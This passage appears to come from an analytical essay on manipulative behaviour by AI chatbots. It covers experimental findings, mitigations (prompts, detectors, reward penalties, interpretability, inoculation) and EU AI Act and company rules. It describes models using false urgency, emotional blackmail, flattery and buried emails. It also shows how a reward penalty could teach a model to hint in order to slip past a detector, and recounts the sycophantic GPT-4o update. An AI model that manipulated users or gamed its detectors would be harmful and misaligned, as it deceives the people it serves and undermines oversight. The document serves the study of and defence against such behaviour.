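CogManip, the test of 15 manipulation strategies, seems to contradict all this. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.89 between a model's total manipulation score and the user's resistance, rated from 0 (complete surrender) to 1 (full independence). If that held for people, counting manipulative techniques would predict their effect very well.

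But GPT-4o simulated the users and also served as the judge. After rating a conversation as highly manipulative, it may be more likely to rate the user as giving in. When playing a user, it may give in because characters in such scenes usually do. Either tendency would produce a strong correlation that isn't evidence of how people respond.

Each of the 65 data points is also an average of the 200 conversations that one of 13 models had in one of five kinds of situation, and averaging can make a weak relationship look very strong. Suppose that only 10% of the variation in each score comes from differences between these 65 groups, and that those differences are perfectly correlated, with more manipulation always meaning less resistance. The other 90% is unrelated noise within the groups. The correlation across single conversations would then be −0.10, so how manipulative a conversation was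 would barely predict the user's resistance. Averaging each group's 200 conversations would remove nearly all the noise, and the correlation between the averages would be −0.96.

Another reason for caution is that simulated users may give in to emotional pressure more easily than people do. Among simulated users, emotional blackmail had the strongest link with low resistance, at −0.81. Among real people, appeals to guilt were associated with less persuasion in the policy conversations, and pleading was the least effective way for a companion chatbot to delay a user's goodbye. These are different measures of different techniques, so the comparison is only suggestive.

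Results differ in other simulations. In Zaman and colleagues' debating task, models argued for false claims before a panel of jurors. The jurors' views shifted by similar amounts whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, and their prior beliefs mattered much more.

### What this means for double impact

El-Sayed and colleagues predict in their "double impact" argument that reducing manipulation will also prevent harmful outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues' results give little support for using cues to estimate a model's effects before releasing it. They had hoped developers could do this if cues strongly predicted outcomes.

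The double-impact argument could still be right. A technique can make changes of mind worse without making them more common, and an experiment that counts only changes of mind would miss that.

This is more than a theoretical possibility, because settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more false claims, and someone who relies on false claims will probably choose worse on average. But these experiments measured political opinions, and nobody can judge whether a view on immigration is right or wrong for a particular person the way they could judge her choice of insurance.

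The randomised trial by Sabour and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the aim or the method matters more, because its participants could choose options that were clearly bad for them. Giving an assistant a list of manipulation strategies made little difference, which is some evidence that the aim matters more. But no assistant pursued the harmful aim using only honest arguments, so the trial doesn't cleanly separate the two.

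## Detecting and training out manipulative mechanisms

Developers can try to reduce manipulative cues before knowing how much each one changes people's minds. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues proposed several methods: testing models for manipulation, forbidding it in the prompt, detecting it with other software, penalising it during training, using AI systems to help people supervise models, and studying models' internal workings. Developers had already used many of these methods against problems such as hate speech, but aiming them at particular mechanisms of persuasion was new.

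### Testing models before release

An evaluation gives a model the chance to manipulate someone and records what it does. In "Make Me Say", a game from OpenAI, one model has to get a second model, which plays a human, to use a secret codeword without becoming suspicious. Developers can run the game thousands of times, but the score depends partly on how gullible the second model is. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore wanted experiments with people as a check. They were developing one in which a model tries to persuade participants to do something harmless, such as downloading a fake virus. But participants who expect a trick will be on their guard, and some people are much more cautious than others to begin with.

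In red teaming, testers set out to make a model misbehave, for instance by repeatedly trying to get it to gaslight them. Red teaming suits manipulative techniques that models seldom use unprovoked. It can show how to trigger gaslighting, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. Flattery needs no provocation, so a developer would learn more about it from a sample of ordinary conversations.

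Simulated conversations can give misleading rates of manipulation. In Akbulut and colleagues' artificial conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people, whether or not it was told to manipulate. A simulation may still show whether a new version of a model is better than the last one. Developers also need to test models on several tasks, since a model's rank on one of Zaman and colleagues' tasks was a poor predictor of its rank on the others.

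### Instructions against manipulation

The easiest mitigation is to tell the model not to manipulate people. A developer can list forbidden techniques, add examples of acceptable replies, or give the model a role such as "neutral and objective news reporter". Prompting works best for techniques that are easy to name, such as appeals to guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues warned that such prompts are fragile and that it is hard to find out why one failed.

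Yue and colleagues tested how much prompts matter in 4,000 additional conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. A protective prompt told the model to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. A harmful one gave it extra goals, such as steering the user towards an option or making the user more dependent. These are the changes in DeepSeek's average scores, on scales from 0 to 10:

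| Strategy | Harmful prompt | Protective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| False authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Conceding a minor point to win the main one | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The simulated users also resisted more under the protective prompt than under the standard one, and less under the harmful one. But the standard prompt had already given the model a hidden target, described the user's weaknesses and asked for a plan to reach the target. The protective prompt therefore improved an assistant that had been set up to manipulate, and an ordinary assistant may have less room for improvement.

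Neither prompt had much effect on how well users resisted GPT-5.4. Yue and colleagues suggest that its safety training stopped the harmful goals from turning into pressure on users. That is plausible, and it would mean that prompts matter most for models with weaker safety training.

Zaman and colleagues found that explicitly prohibiting manipulation in the prompt can work well. With this ban, all six models stayed below a 5% threshold in the bargaining, selling and committee tasks. The ban failed in the debating task, where the model still had to argue for a false claim. It also failed for Llama 3.3 70B in the email task. Although the model was told never to let a message's topic affect how it handled the message, it buried messages on the unwelcome topic about 20 percentage points more often than other messages.

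The exact wording of the instructions may matter less than El-Sayed and colleagues feared. Zaman and colleagues tried three versions in the bargaining and selling tasks and got similar results with each. The debate suggests a more basic problem, that a ban can't do much when the task itself is to convince people of something false.

Companies also put performance targets in prompts, such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric". Zaman and colleagues conclude that these have almost no effect unless something in the task's reward structure changes too. In the selling task, for example, they told models that nobody was tracking their performance, that each sale earned 10 points, or that it earned 100. They measured the effect as a slope, where 0 means that the incentive made no difference:

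| Task | Type of incentive, according to Zaman and colleagues | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Selling | Verbal | 0.010 |
| Debating | Verbal | 0.014 |
| Sharing a fund | Verbal | 0.054 |
| Sorting email | Verbal | 0.079 |
| Committee | Binding | 0.181 |
| Bargaining | Binding | 0.250 |

This null result is weaker than it looks. The committee incentive was also only a sentence in the prompt, and the paper's appendix lists it as verbal. The email average obscures slopes of about 0.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, which are as large as the committee average. The slopes also come from different measures of manipulation, so the paper warns against comparing their sizes across tasks.

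Only the bargaining incentive rewarded honesty, by penalizing models that misstated how much they valued the tokens. The verbal incentives all rewarded success at the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sentence like "you will be graded on honesty" would help. Developers who want to rely on such a sentence should test it on their model and task.

### A detector for false urgency

A developer can also use software to find manipulative replies. One quick way is to give a language model a definition and a few examples, then have it label each reply. El-Sayed and colleagues caution that a determined person can often get manipulative text past such a detector. Training a dedicated detector typically takes between 100 and 10,000 labelled examples, though they cite one method that performed very well on other safety problems with 80.

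Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online threats, has trained detectors for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. El-Sayed and colleagues think this suggests that detecting manipulative techniques is feasible, but they give no accuracy figures. The three techniques Jigsaw targeted can often be recognized from the wording. False urgency is harder to detect, because "the fund closes at midnight" reads the same whether or not it's true.

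A developer could build a detector for it in these steps:

1. *Define it.* A reply contains false urgency if it presses the user to act by citing a deadline or shortage that doesn't exist, or that the assistant has no grounds for.
2. *Collect matched examples.* Each pair contains the same reply about the fund, once with a document that confirms the midnight deadline and once with a document that says the fund stays open all year. Other examples should include true emergencies, such as a user who describes the symptoms of a stroke.
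3. *Train the detector on the reply, the conversation and the document.* A detector that sees only the reply must give the same answer for both halves of a pair, so it will be right exactly half the time.
4. *Use it as a filter or as part of the reward in training.*
5. *Test it on new conversations*, including many in which the deadline is real.

Suppose that 10,000 replies include 100 false deadlines and 300 real ones. A filter that reads only the replies might block 90% of anything that sounds urgent, which would be 90 false deadlines and 270 real ones. Three-quarters of what it blocked would be accurate and possibly important. A filter that could also read the fund's documents might still block 90 false deadlines but only 15 (5%) of the real ones. Even then, rewriting a blocked reply would be better than deleting it, because it may contain a date the user needs.

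A filter leaves the model's habits unchanged. To change them, the developer can subtract points during training whenever the detector finds false urgency. Suppose the reward is the user's rating minus half the detector's score, and the detector reads only the reply. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Reply | User's rating | Detector's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Plain answer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.575 |
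| No deadline | "It closes at midnight." | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.350 |
| No deadline | "I'd hate for you to come back tomorrow and find it gone." | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.700 |
| Real deadline | States the deadline | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| Real deadline | Leaves it out | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

The penalty works on the crude lie, which now gets a lower reward than the plain answer. But the hint gets the highest reward because the detector gives it a low score, so training would teach the model to hint. The developer would have to add hints to the detector's training examples and train it again to fix this. The model would also learn to leave out real deadlines. Giving the detector the fund's documents would fix that problem. If its score for the real deadline fell to 0.05, stating the deadline would get a reward of 0.875.

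For the final test, developers should use a different detector or human judges, because the model has learned to pass the first detector. They should count how many real deadlines the model still mentions and check whether appeals to guilt have become more common. They should also repeat the test for each topic. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in conversations about policy because they had validated their judge only on that topic.

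### When ratings reward the wrong thing

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on those predictions. In principle, raters could mark down manipulative replies, but El-Sayed and colleagues warn that they may not notice a manipulative technique, or may even rate a reply higher because of it. Raters also judge a compliment right after reading it, when they can't know whether it will lead someone to make a bad investment next month.

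A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose two replies give the same advice, but one opens with a compliment, and 60% of raters prefer that one. In the usual method, the second model learns a difference in score, d, that reproduces this preference:

1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^(d/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a chatbot that originally complimented users in 10% of its replies (odds of 1 to 9) would end up doing so in more than 85%. The 40% of raters who preferred the plain reply would get compliments too.

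An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

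The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the problem, and the next day it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI named the ratings as one of several likely contributors, so the episode doesn't show how much harm they did on their own. A trial with users was a poor safeguard because, if people like being flattered, a more flattering model will do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training. A better test would be to describe the same dispute to the model twice, once from each person's side. If the model tells both of them that they were right, it is probably flattering at least one of them.

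Penalties may also fail because training a model to avoid a behaviour could make that behaviour easier to trigger with the right prompt. El-Sayed and colleagues mention this hypothesis, called the "Waluigi effect", but say it is unclear how far it happens. Developers can check for it by repeating their red teaming after training.

### Supervision by AI and a look inside the model

As models become more capable, people may stop noticing their subtler manipulative techniques. Other AI systems can help people detect them. An AI critic can point out problems in a reply before a person rates it, or two models can debate whether the reply is manipulative. In *constitutional AI*, people write a list of rules, a model uses them to criticise and revise replies, and the revised replies become training data. These methods suit deception and cherry-picking because a critic can check claims and list the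 facts that a reply left out.

In one transcript from Zaman and colleagues' debating task, a model had to defend the true claim that Missouri repealed its school segregation laws about 22 years after the Supreme Court ruled such laws unconstitutional in 1954. GPT-5.5, arguing the other side, replied that the ruling had already ended the laws and that the later repeal was only "clerical/statutory cleanup". The first model admitted that it had no reliable source for the date and conceded the whole debate. It was honest about its uncertainty, but its opponent won by redefining a word. A single transcript doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that judges should check a concession as carefully as a claim.

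AI judges' scores can also differ from people's. Yue and colleagues had 14 people score 1,680 conversations from their study. After adjustment for each person's scoring habits, the human scores correlated with the AI judge's at 0.46, so the judge's scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. A developer who trained a model to score well with this judge would be training it partly on quirks in the judge's scoring.

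Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model's internal activity produces its replies. Their methods could detect manipulation without anyone having to read a manipulative reply and resist it. They might also distinguish honest neutrality from false neutrality, which can look identical in text. But this is difficult because large models have billions of parameters, and a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues thought existing methods for detecting lies from a model's internal activity had serious limitations.

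*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) made some progress on detecting and reducing sycophancy. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it was told to be sycophantic with its activity when it was told not to be, and used the average difference to find a direction associated with sycophancy. They could then measure how far the activity moved in that direction, or push it the opposite way while the model wrote. They worked with two small models, and pushing too hard made the models worse at other things. The method also needs a trait that researchers can name and reliably produce, so it wouldn't automatically find a manipulative technique that nobody had thought of.

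### Teaching people to recognise techniques

*Inoculation* shows people a weak or harmless example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works, so that they recognise it later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about five techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved people's ability to spot the techniques and to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then showed videos as advertisements on YouTube in a study with 22,632 people. Viewers who answered a question within roughly a day were about 5% better at recognising a technique.

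Inoculation improves people's recognition of manipulation only slightly, though an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. Recognition may also not be enough, since people rated the companion chatbot's "one more thing" as manipulative but didn't much mind it. Inoculation may be least useful against sycophancy, because people who received sycophantic advice often described the chatbot as objective.

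Training people to be suspicious can also make them distrust accurate information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and concluded that players had mostly become more likely to call any news item false, rather than better at telling true from false. For example, someone who learned to distrust every deadline might ignore a real voter registration deadline.

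An experiment on chatbots should therefore include both real and false deadlines. Half the participants would first learn about false urgency, and then everyone would talk to an assistant before making a choice with a known right answer. The training works if people resist the false deadlines but still act on the real ones. The assistant should also be able to change tactics, since someone who has learned to spot a false deadline may still give in to flattery.

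### Subtler techniques, real emotions and remaining harm

The main worry about all these methods is that models will replace obvious techniques with subtler ones. Some evidence supports this. Under the protective prompt, DeepSeek's scores rose for false neutrality and also for blurring concepts, shifting blame onto the user, and claiming to share the user's goals while pursuing others. Williams and colleagues' filtered model stopped lying about bookings and began nudging users instead.

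Yue and colleagues reply that the increases may reflect cautious wording and that those strategies had less effect on their simulated users. Even if some of the replacement is real, a model that hints at a deadline may do less damage than one that invents it. But nobody can tell from a drop in false deadlines alone whether the model does less damage. Developers should test for techniques that weren't on the list they trained against, preferably using testers who haven't seen it.

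Another objection is that penalties for emotional appeals will also remove honest ones. Suppose a man has chest pain and asks a chatbot whether he can wait until Monday to see a doctor. He should be told "You could die if you wait," even though it is frightening. A model that has learned to avoid frightening people might instead tell him that some sources recommend prompt attention.

As with deadlines, developers can reduce this problem by training on pairs of examples in which the same words are justified in one and unjustified in the other. This is harder for guilt, because developers can't look up in a document how guilty someone ought to feel. A stricter rule may still make sense in some settings. A companion app has no good reason to make people feel guilty for saying goodbye, so its developer can forbid that outright, but a chatbot that helps someone write an apology has to be able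 to discuss guilt.

Reducing a model's manipulative cues doesn't necessarily reduce harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, the model used far more cues when instructed to manipulate, but it wasn't significantly more persuasive. Removing some cues could even make a model more persuasive. If appeals to guilt and fear put people off, an assistant that stopped using them might persuade more people to invest in a risky fund.

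There are good reasons to reduce manipulative cues. Lying to people or frightening them needlessly wrongs them even when it doesn't work. Explicit instructions to manipulate also strengthened more beliefs in finance and flipped more in health, so the policy result may not hold everywhere. But neither reason shows that reducing cues will protect people's money or health. A developer could check this by running the test with two equivalent insurance plans before and after a mitigation, and counting how many people choose the more expensive one.

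If just as many people choose the risky fund after filters remove flattery and false deadlines, the assistant's goal may be the problem. Yue and colleagues recommend auditing system prompts and hidden objectives as well as replies. In the investment conversation, that would mean finding the instruction to favour the risky fund, which the filters would not have removed.

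## Laws and company policies: rules on techniques and rules on results

Whoever told the investment assistant to favour the risky fund may also have broken the law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that supply AI systems or use them in their business. Article 5(1)(a) bans some forms of manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

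### The ban on manipulation, element by element

Article 5(1)(a), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, is one long sentence. A system falls under the ban only if all of these are true:

- *Technique:* it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- *Distortion:* the objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
- *Impaired decision:* it does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
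- *Significant harm:* the result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban therefore applies only to practices that meet both a test of mechanism and an outcome threshold. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, process harm alone doesn't break this law, and neither does outcome harm from honest persuasion.

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, which would have left out nearly everything a chatbot writes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. The Act doesn't define any of the three types. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* fill in much of the detail, but they don't bind the courts.

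The guidelines mostly don't require intent, despite the word "purposefully". A system can use a prohibited technique that nobody intended it to use, for instance because its training data were full of manipulation or because manipulative replies earned good ratings. "Incidental" manipulation doesn't count if the provider took appropriate precautions. A model's accidental falsehoods usually don't count either, especially if the provider warned users about them and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. It isn't obvious when a habit learned in training stops being incidental, but tying the answer to precautions at least gives developers a reason to look for such habits.

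The guidelines describe manipulation as covert in most cases, but the ban also covers influence that people notice and still can't resist. A companion app's guilt trip, for example, isn't exempt just because the user recognizes it.

The Commission borrows from EU consumer law in deciding what counts as distortion. An authority must prove only that the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the targeted group, not that anyone's behaviour changed. If the system tailors its manipulation to each person, the authority can consider a particular individual instead. That exception could become the norm for chatbots, which adapt to each user.

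In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected that an earlier draft of the Act protected behaviour but not preferences. Suppose a chatbot spends the spring making someone fond of speculative investments, and she buys one in the autumn. Nothing in the conversation about the purchase may look manipulative. The final text still refers to behaviour, but the guidelines partly address the objection because they include the formation of opinions and beliefs and don't require the harm to follow quickly. An authority would still have to show a plausible link between the spring conversations and the purchase.

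The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on its severity, its cumulative effects, whether it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises usually don't count as significant harm. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the users' health improves. On El-Sayed and colleagues' view, those users have still suffered a process harm.

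### Exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires distortion and significant harm, but it doesn't require an impaired decision, because the people it protects are already less able to make an informed one. The European Commission gives two financial examples: promoting deceptive investment schemes to older people with reduced cognitive capacity, and targeting people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

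Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as specific situations, but loneliness can't, since anyone may experience it, and grief probably can't for the same reason. The draft that Franklin and colleagues discussed also mentioned personality traits, which the final text leaves out. A model that learns to target gullible users, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulations, would therefore fall under Article 5(1)(b) only if their gullibility came from something like age or disability. Otherwise an authority would have to use Article 5(1)(a).

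### What stays lawful

The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Consent can also matter. A language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if its users know about them and freely agree.

Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, even if an AI system personalises it. The Commission also says persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, which is an odd thing to expect of advertising. A shoe shop wants the sale even if the customer doesn't need shoes. Its advertisement is lawful because it doesn't use a prohibited technique in a seriously harmful way, and nobody has to show that their interests align.

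### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The formal power to enforce the bans begins on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*, which cites the Commission's service desk.

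No authority appears to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) yet, so nobody knows how a court would interpret "significant harm". The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

Regulators have so far turned to other laws. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after X's Grok tool produced sexualised images. That August, the EU added ChatGPT to a list of digital services that face closer legal scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

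Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are automated. This disclosure helps people who would otherwise think they were writing to a human. But Krook argues that it doesn't stop users from becoming attached to a chatbot, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen trust.

### The Code of Practice

Article 5 covers AI systems, the products people use. The Act sets separate duties for the general-purpose models those products are built on. The Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address several risks of large-scale harm, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks.

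The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps providers show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, defined as the risk that a model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition lists mechanisms, but whether it applies depends on scale and stakes. It also does not require persuasion to be manipulative, so a model that swayed millions of voters with mostly accurate arguments could raise the same concern.

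A provider that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to work out how such harm might happen, evaluate its model for the risk, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. It must then apply safeguards, report to the Commission's AI Office, and track serious incidents after release, but the Code doesn't forbid any specific wording.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. Providers must meet the underlying duties even if they don't sign the voluntary Code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Some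 of the procedure was still unsettled in October 2026, when *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft rules on how long the AI Office has to impose a fine.

### Three companies' rules

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds at which a model would need extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. The company's November 2025 framework report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached this threshold. Akbulut and colleagues found that the same model changed more minds than static cards did on policy and finance. The two results are compatible, because persuading people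 better than cards do falls far short of causing severe harm.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework from 2023 until April 2025, when it removed the category. The revised framework focuses on severe harms that happen instantly or cannot be remedied, and persuasion usually works slowly. OpenAI said it would handle the risk by limiting political campaigning with its products, investigating misuse, and applying the Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave. Under the Model Spec, models should not flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own, including through psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. A sales target set by a business is not clearly the model's own agenda, but inventing a deadline to meet that target would still break the Model Spec's honesty rules.

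Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets Claude influence people through evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it does, but the constitution bars them from having it manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency.

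The OpenAI and Anthropic documents set rules on techniques, and these rules apply even when no harm results. They can be this strict because breaking them doesn't lead to a fine. But models don't always follow published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### The investment example under each rule

These verdicts apply the rules to the invented conversation, assuming it took place in the EU. No court or company has decided such a case.

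| Rule | Would it catch the assistant? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not: the deadline is deceptive, but the likely loss is small | After a complaint or inspection |
| Article 5(1)(b) | No, unless it exploited her age, disability or circumstances | After a complaint or inspection |
| EU consumer law | Yes, for the deadline | After a complaint or inspection |
| Code of Practice | Not for one conversation, but the model's provider should assess whether it could do this to large numbers of people | Before release and during use |
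| Google DeepMind's threshold | No, unless the model could cause severe harm this way | In tests of the model's capabilities |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, for the deadline and probably the compliment | In training and when the model replies |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, for the deadline and probably the compliment | In training and when the model replies |

None of these rules objects to the accurate remarks about her savings.

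Under Article 5(1)(a), the deadline meets every requirement except harm. It rushed her decision, but she could spare the money, so a $250 loss is unlikely to count as significant. The loss probably would count if the same assistant were persuading pensioners to invest everything they had.

Good returns from the fund wouldn't help the company much, since the ban covers harm that was reasonably likely. This avoids an odd result of sorting by outcome alone, where the same conduct would not be an offence if the fund happened to do well.

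Consumer law covers a false deadline more easily. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, and its list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely claiming that an offer is about to end in order to rush a customer.

The company rules could take effect earliest, before the woman reads the lie. But they help only if the assistant runs on a model whose developer has such rules and has trained the model to follow them. Somebody who wants a dishonest sales assistant can choose a different model.

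### For and against a harm threshold

The main argument for a harm threshold is that the techniques are too common to ban outright. Shop assistants compliment customers, and charities make people feel guilty. If any compliment or appeal to guilt could lead to a fine of 7% of turnover, companies might stop their chatbots from saying anything that sounded like encouragement. The European Commission similarly argues that the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. A threshold also lets regulators spend their limited time on the worst cases.

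The argument that a threshold gives companies legal certainty is less convincing. The Act doesn't define "significant harm", and the guidelines leave it to case-by-case assessment. A company knows whether its chatbot invented a deadline, but it may not know how badly a customer's finances will suffer. A precise description of the banned conduct is often clearer. The EU took that approach with its newer ban on systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The text of the ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), has no harm threshold.

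The strongest objection concerns small harms to many people. In the earlier invented calculation, flattery cost users more in total than a fabricated expert did, but an authority might find significant harm only among the expert's victims, who lost $1,000 each. The guidelines count the number of people affected, but they also require the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". Together, these statements suggest that the number of people affected can make a borderline harm significant, but can't do the same for losses that are minor for each person.

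Harm that builds up slowly may also escape the Act. Krook thinks the Act is unlikely to prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's mental health through months of seemingly insignificant conversations. The guidelines cover cumulative psychological harm, but they exclude harm from outside causes that the provider couldn't foresee. A person who becomes depressed over a year has usually had other troubles too, and the provider will point to them as the cause.

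The ban can still cover a failed attempt, because it applies to the system rather than to one conversation. A lie that this woman sees through may still be likely to harm the next customer. The ban does not cover an attempt that would do little damage even if it worked.

A defender of the threshold can reply that other laws cover the lesser cases, as consumer law does for the deadline. The EU could extend that approach by banning a short list of techniques, such as invented deadlines and fake experts, with modest fines and no need to prove harm. It could keep the 7% fine for manipulation that is likely to do serious damage. Inspectors can check whether a deadline is real, but flattery would be a poor candidate for the list because they can't check whether a compliment was deserved.

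Consumer law helps only when somebody is selling something, which leaves politics poorly covered. If a free chatbot misleads a woman about a referendum and she votes against her own values, she has bought nothing and suffered none of the four main kinds of harm in the guidelines. EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to disclose paid messages and get explicit consent before using personal data to target those messages, but a chatbot's answer to a voter's question isn't normally an advertisement. The Code of Practice calls for providers to assess and reduce the risk of influence over large populations, but it gives the misled voter no legal claim.
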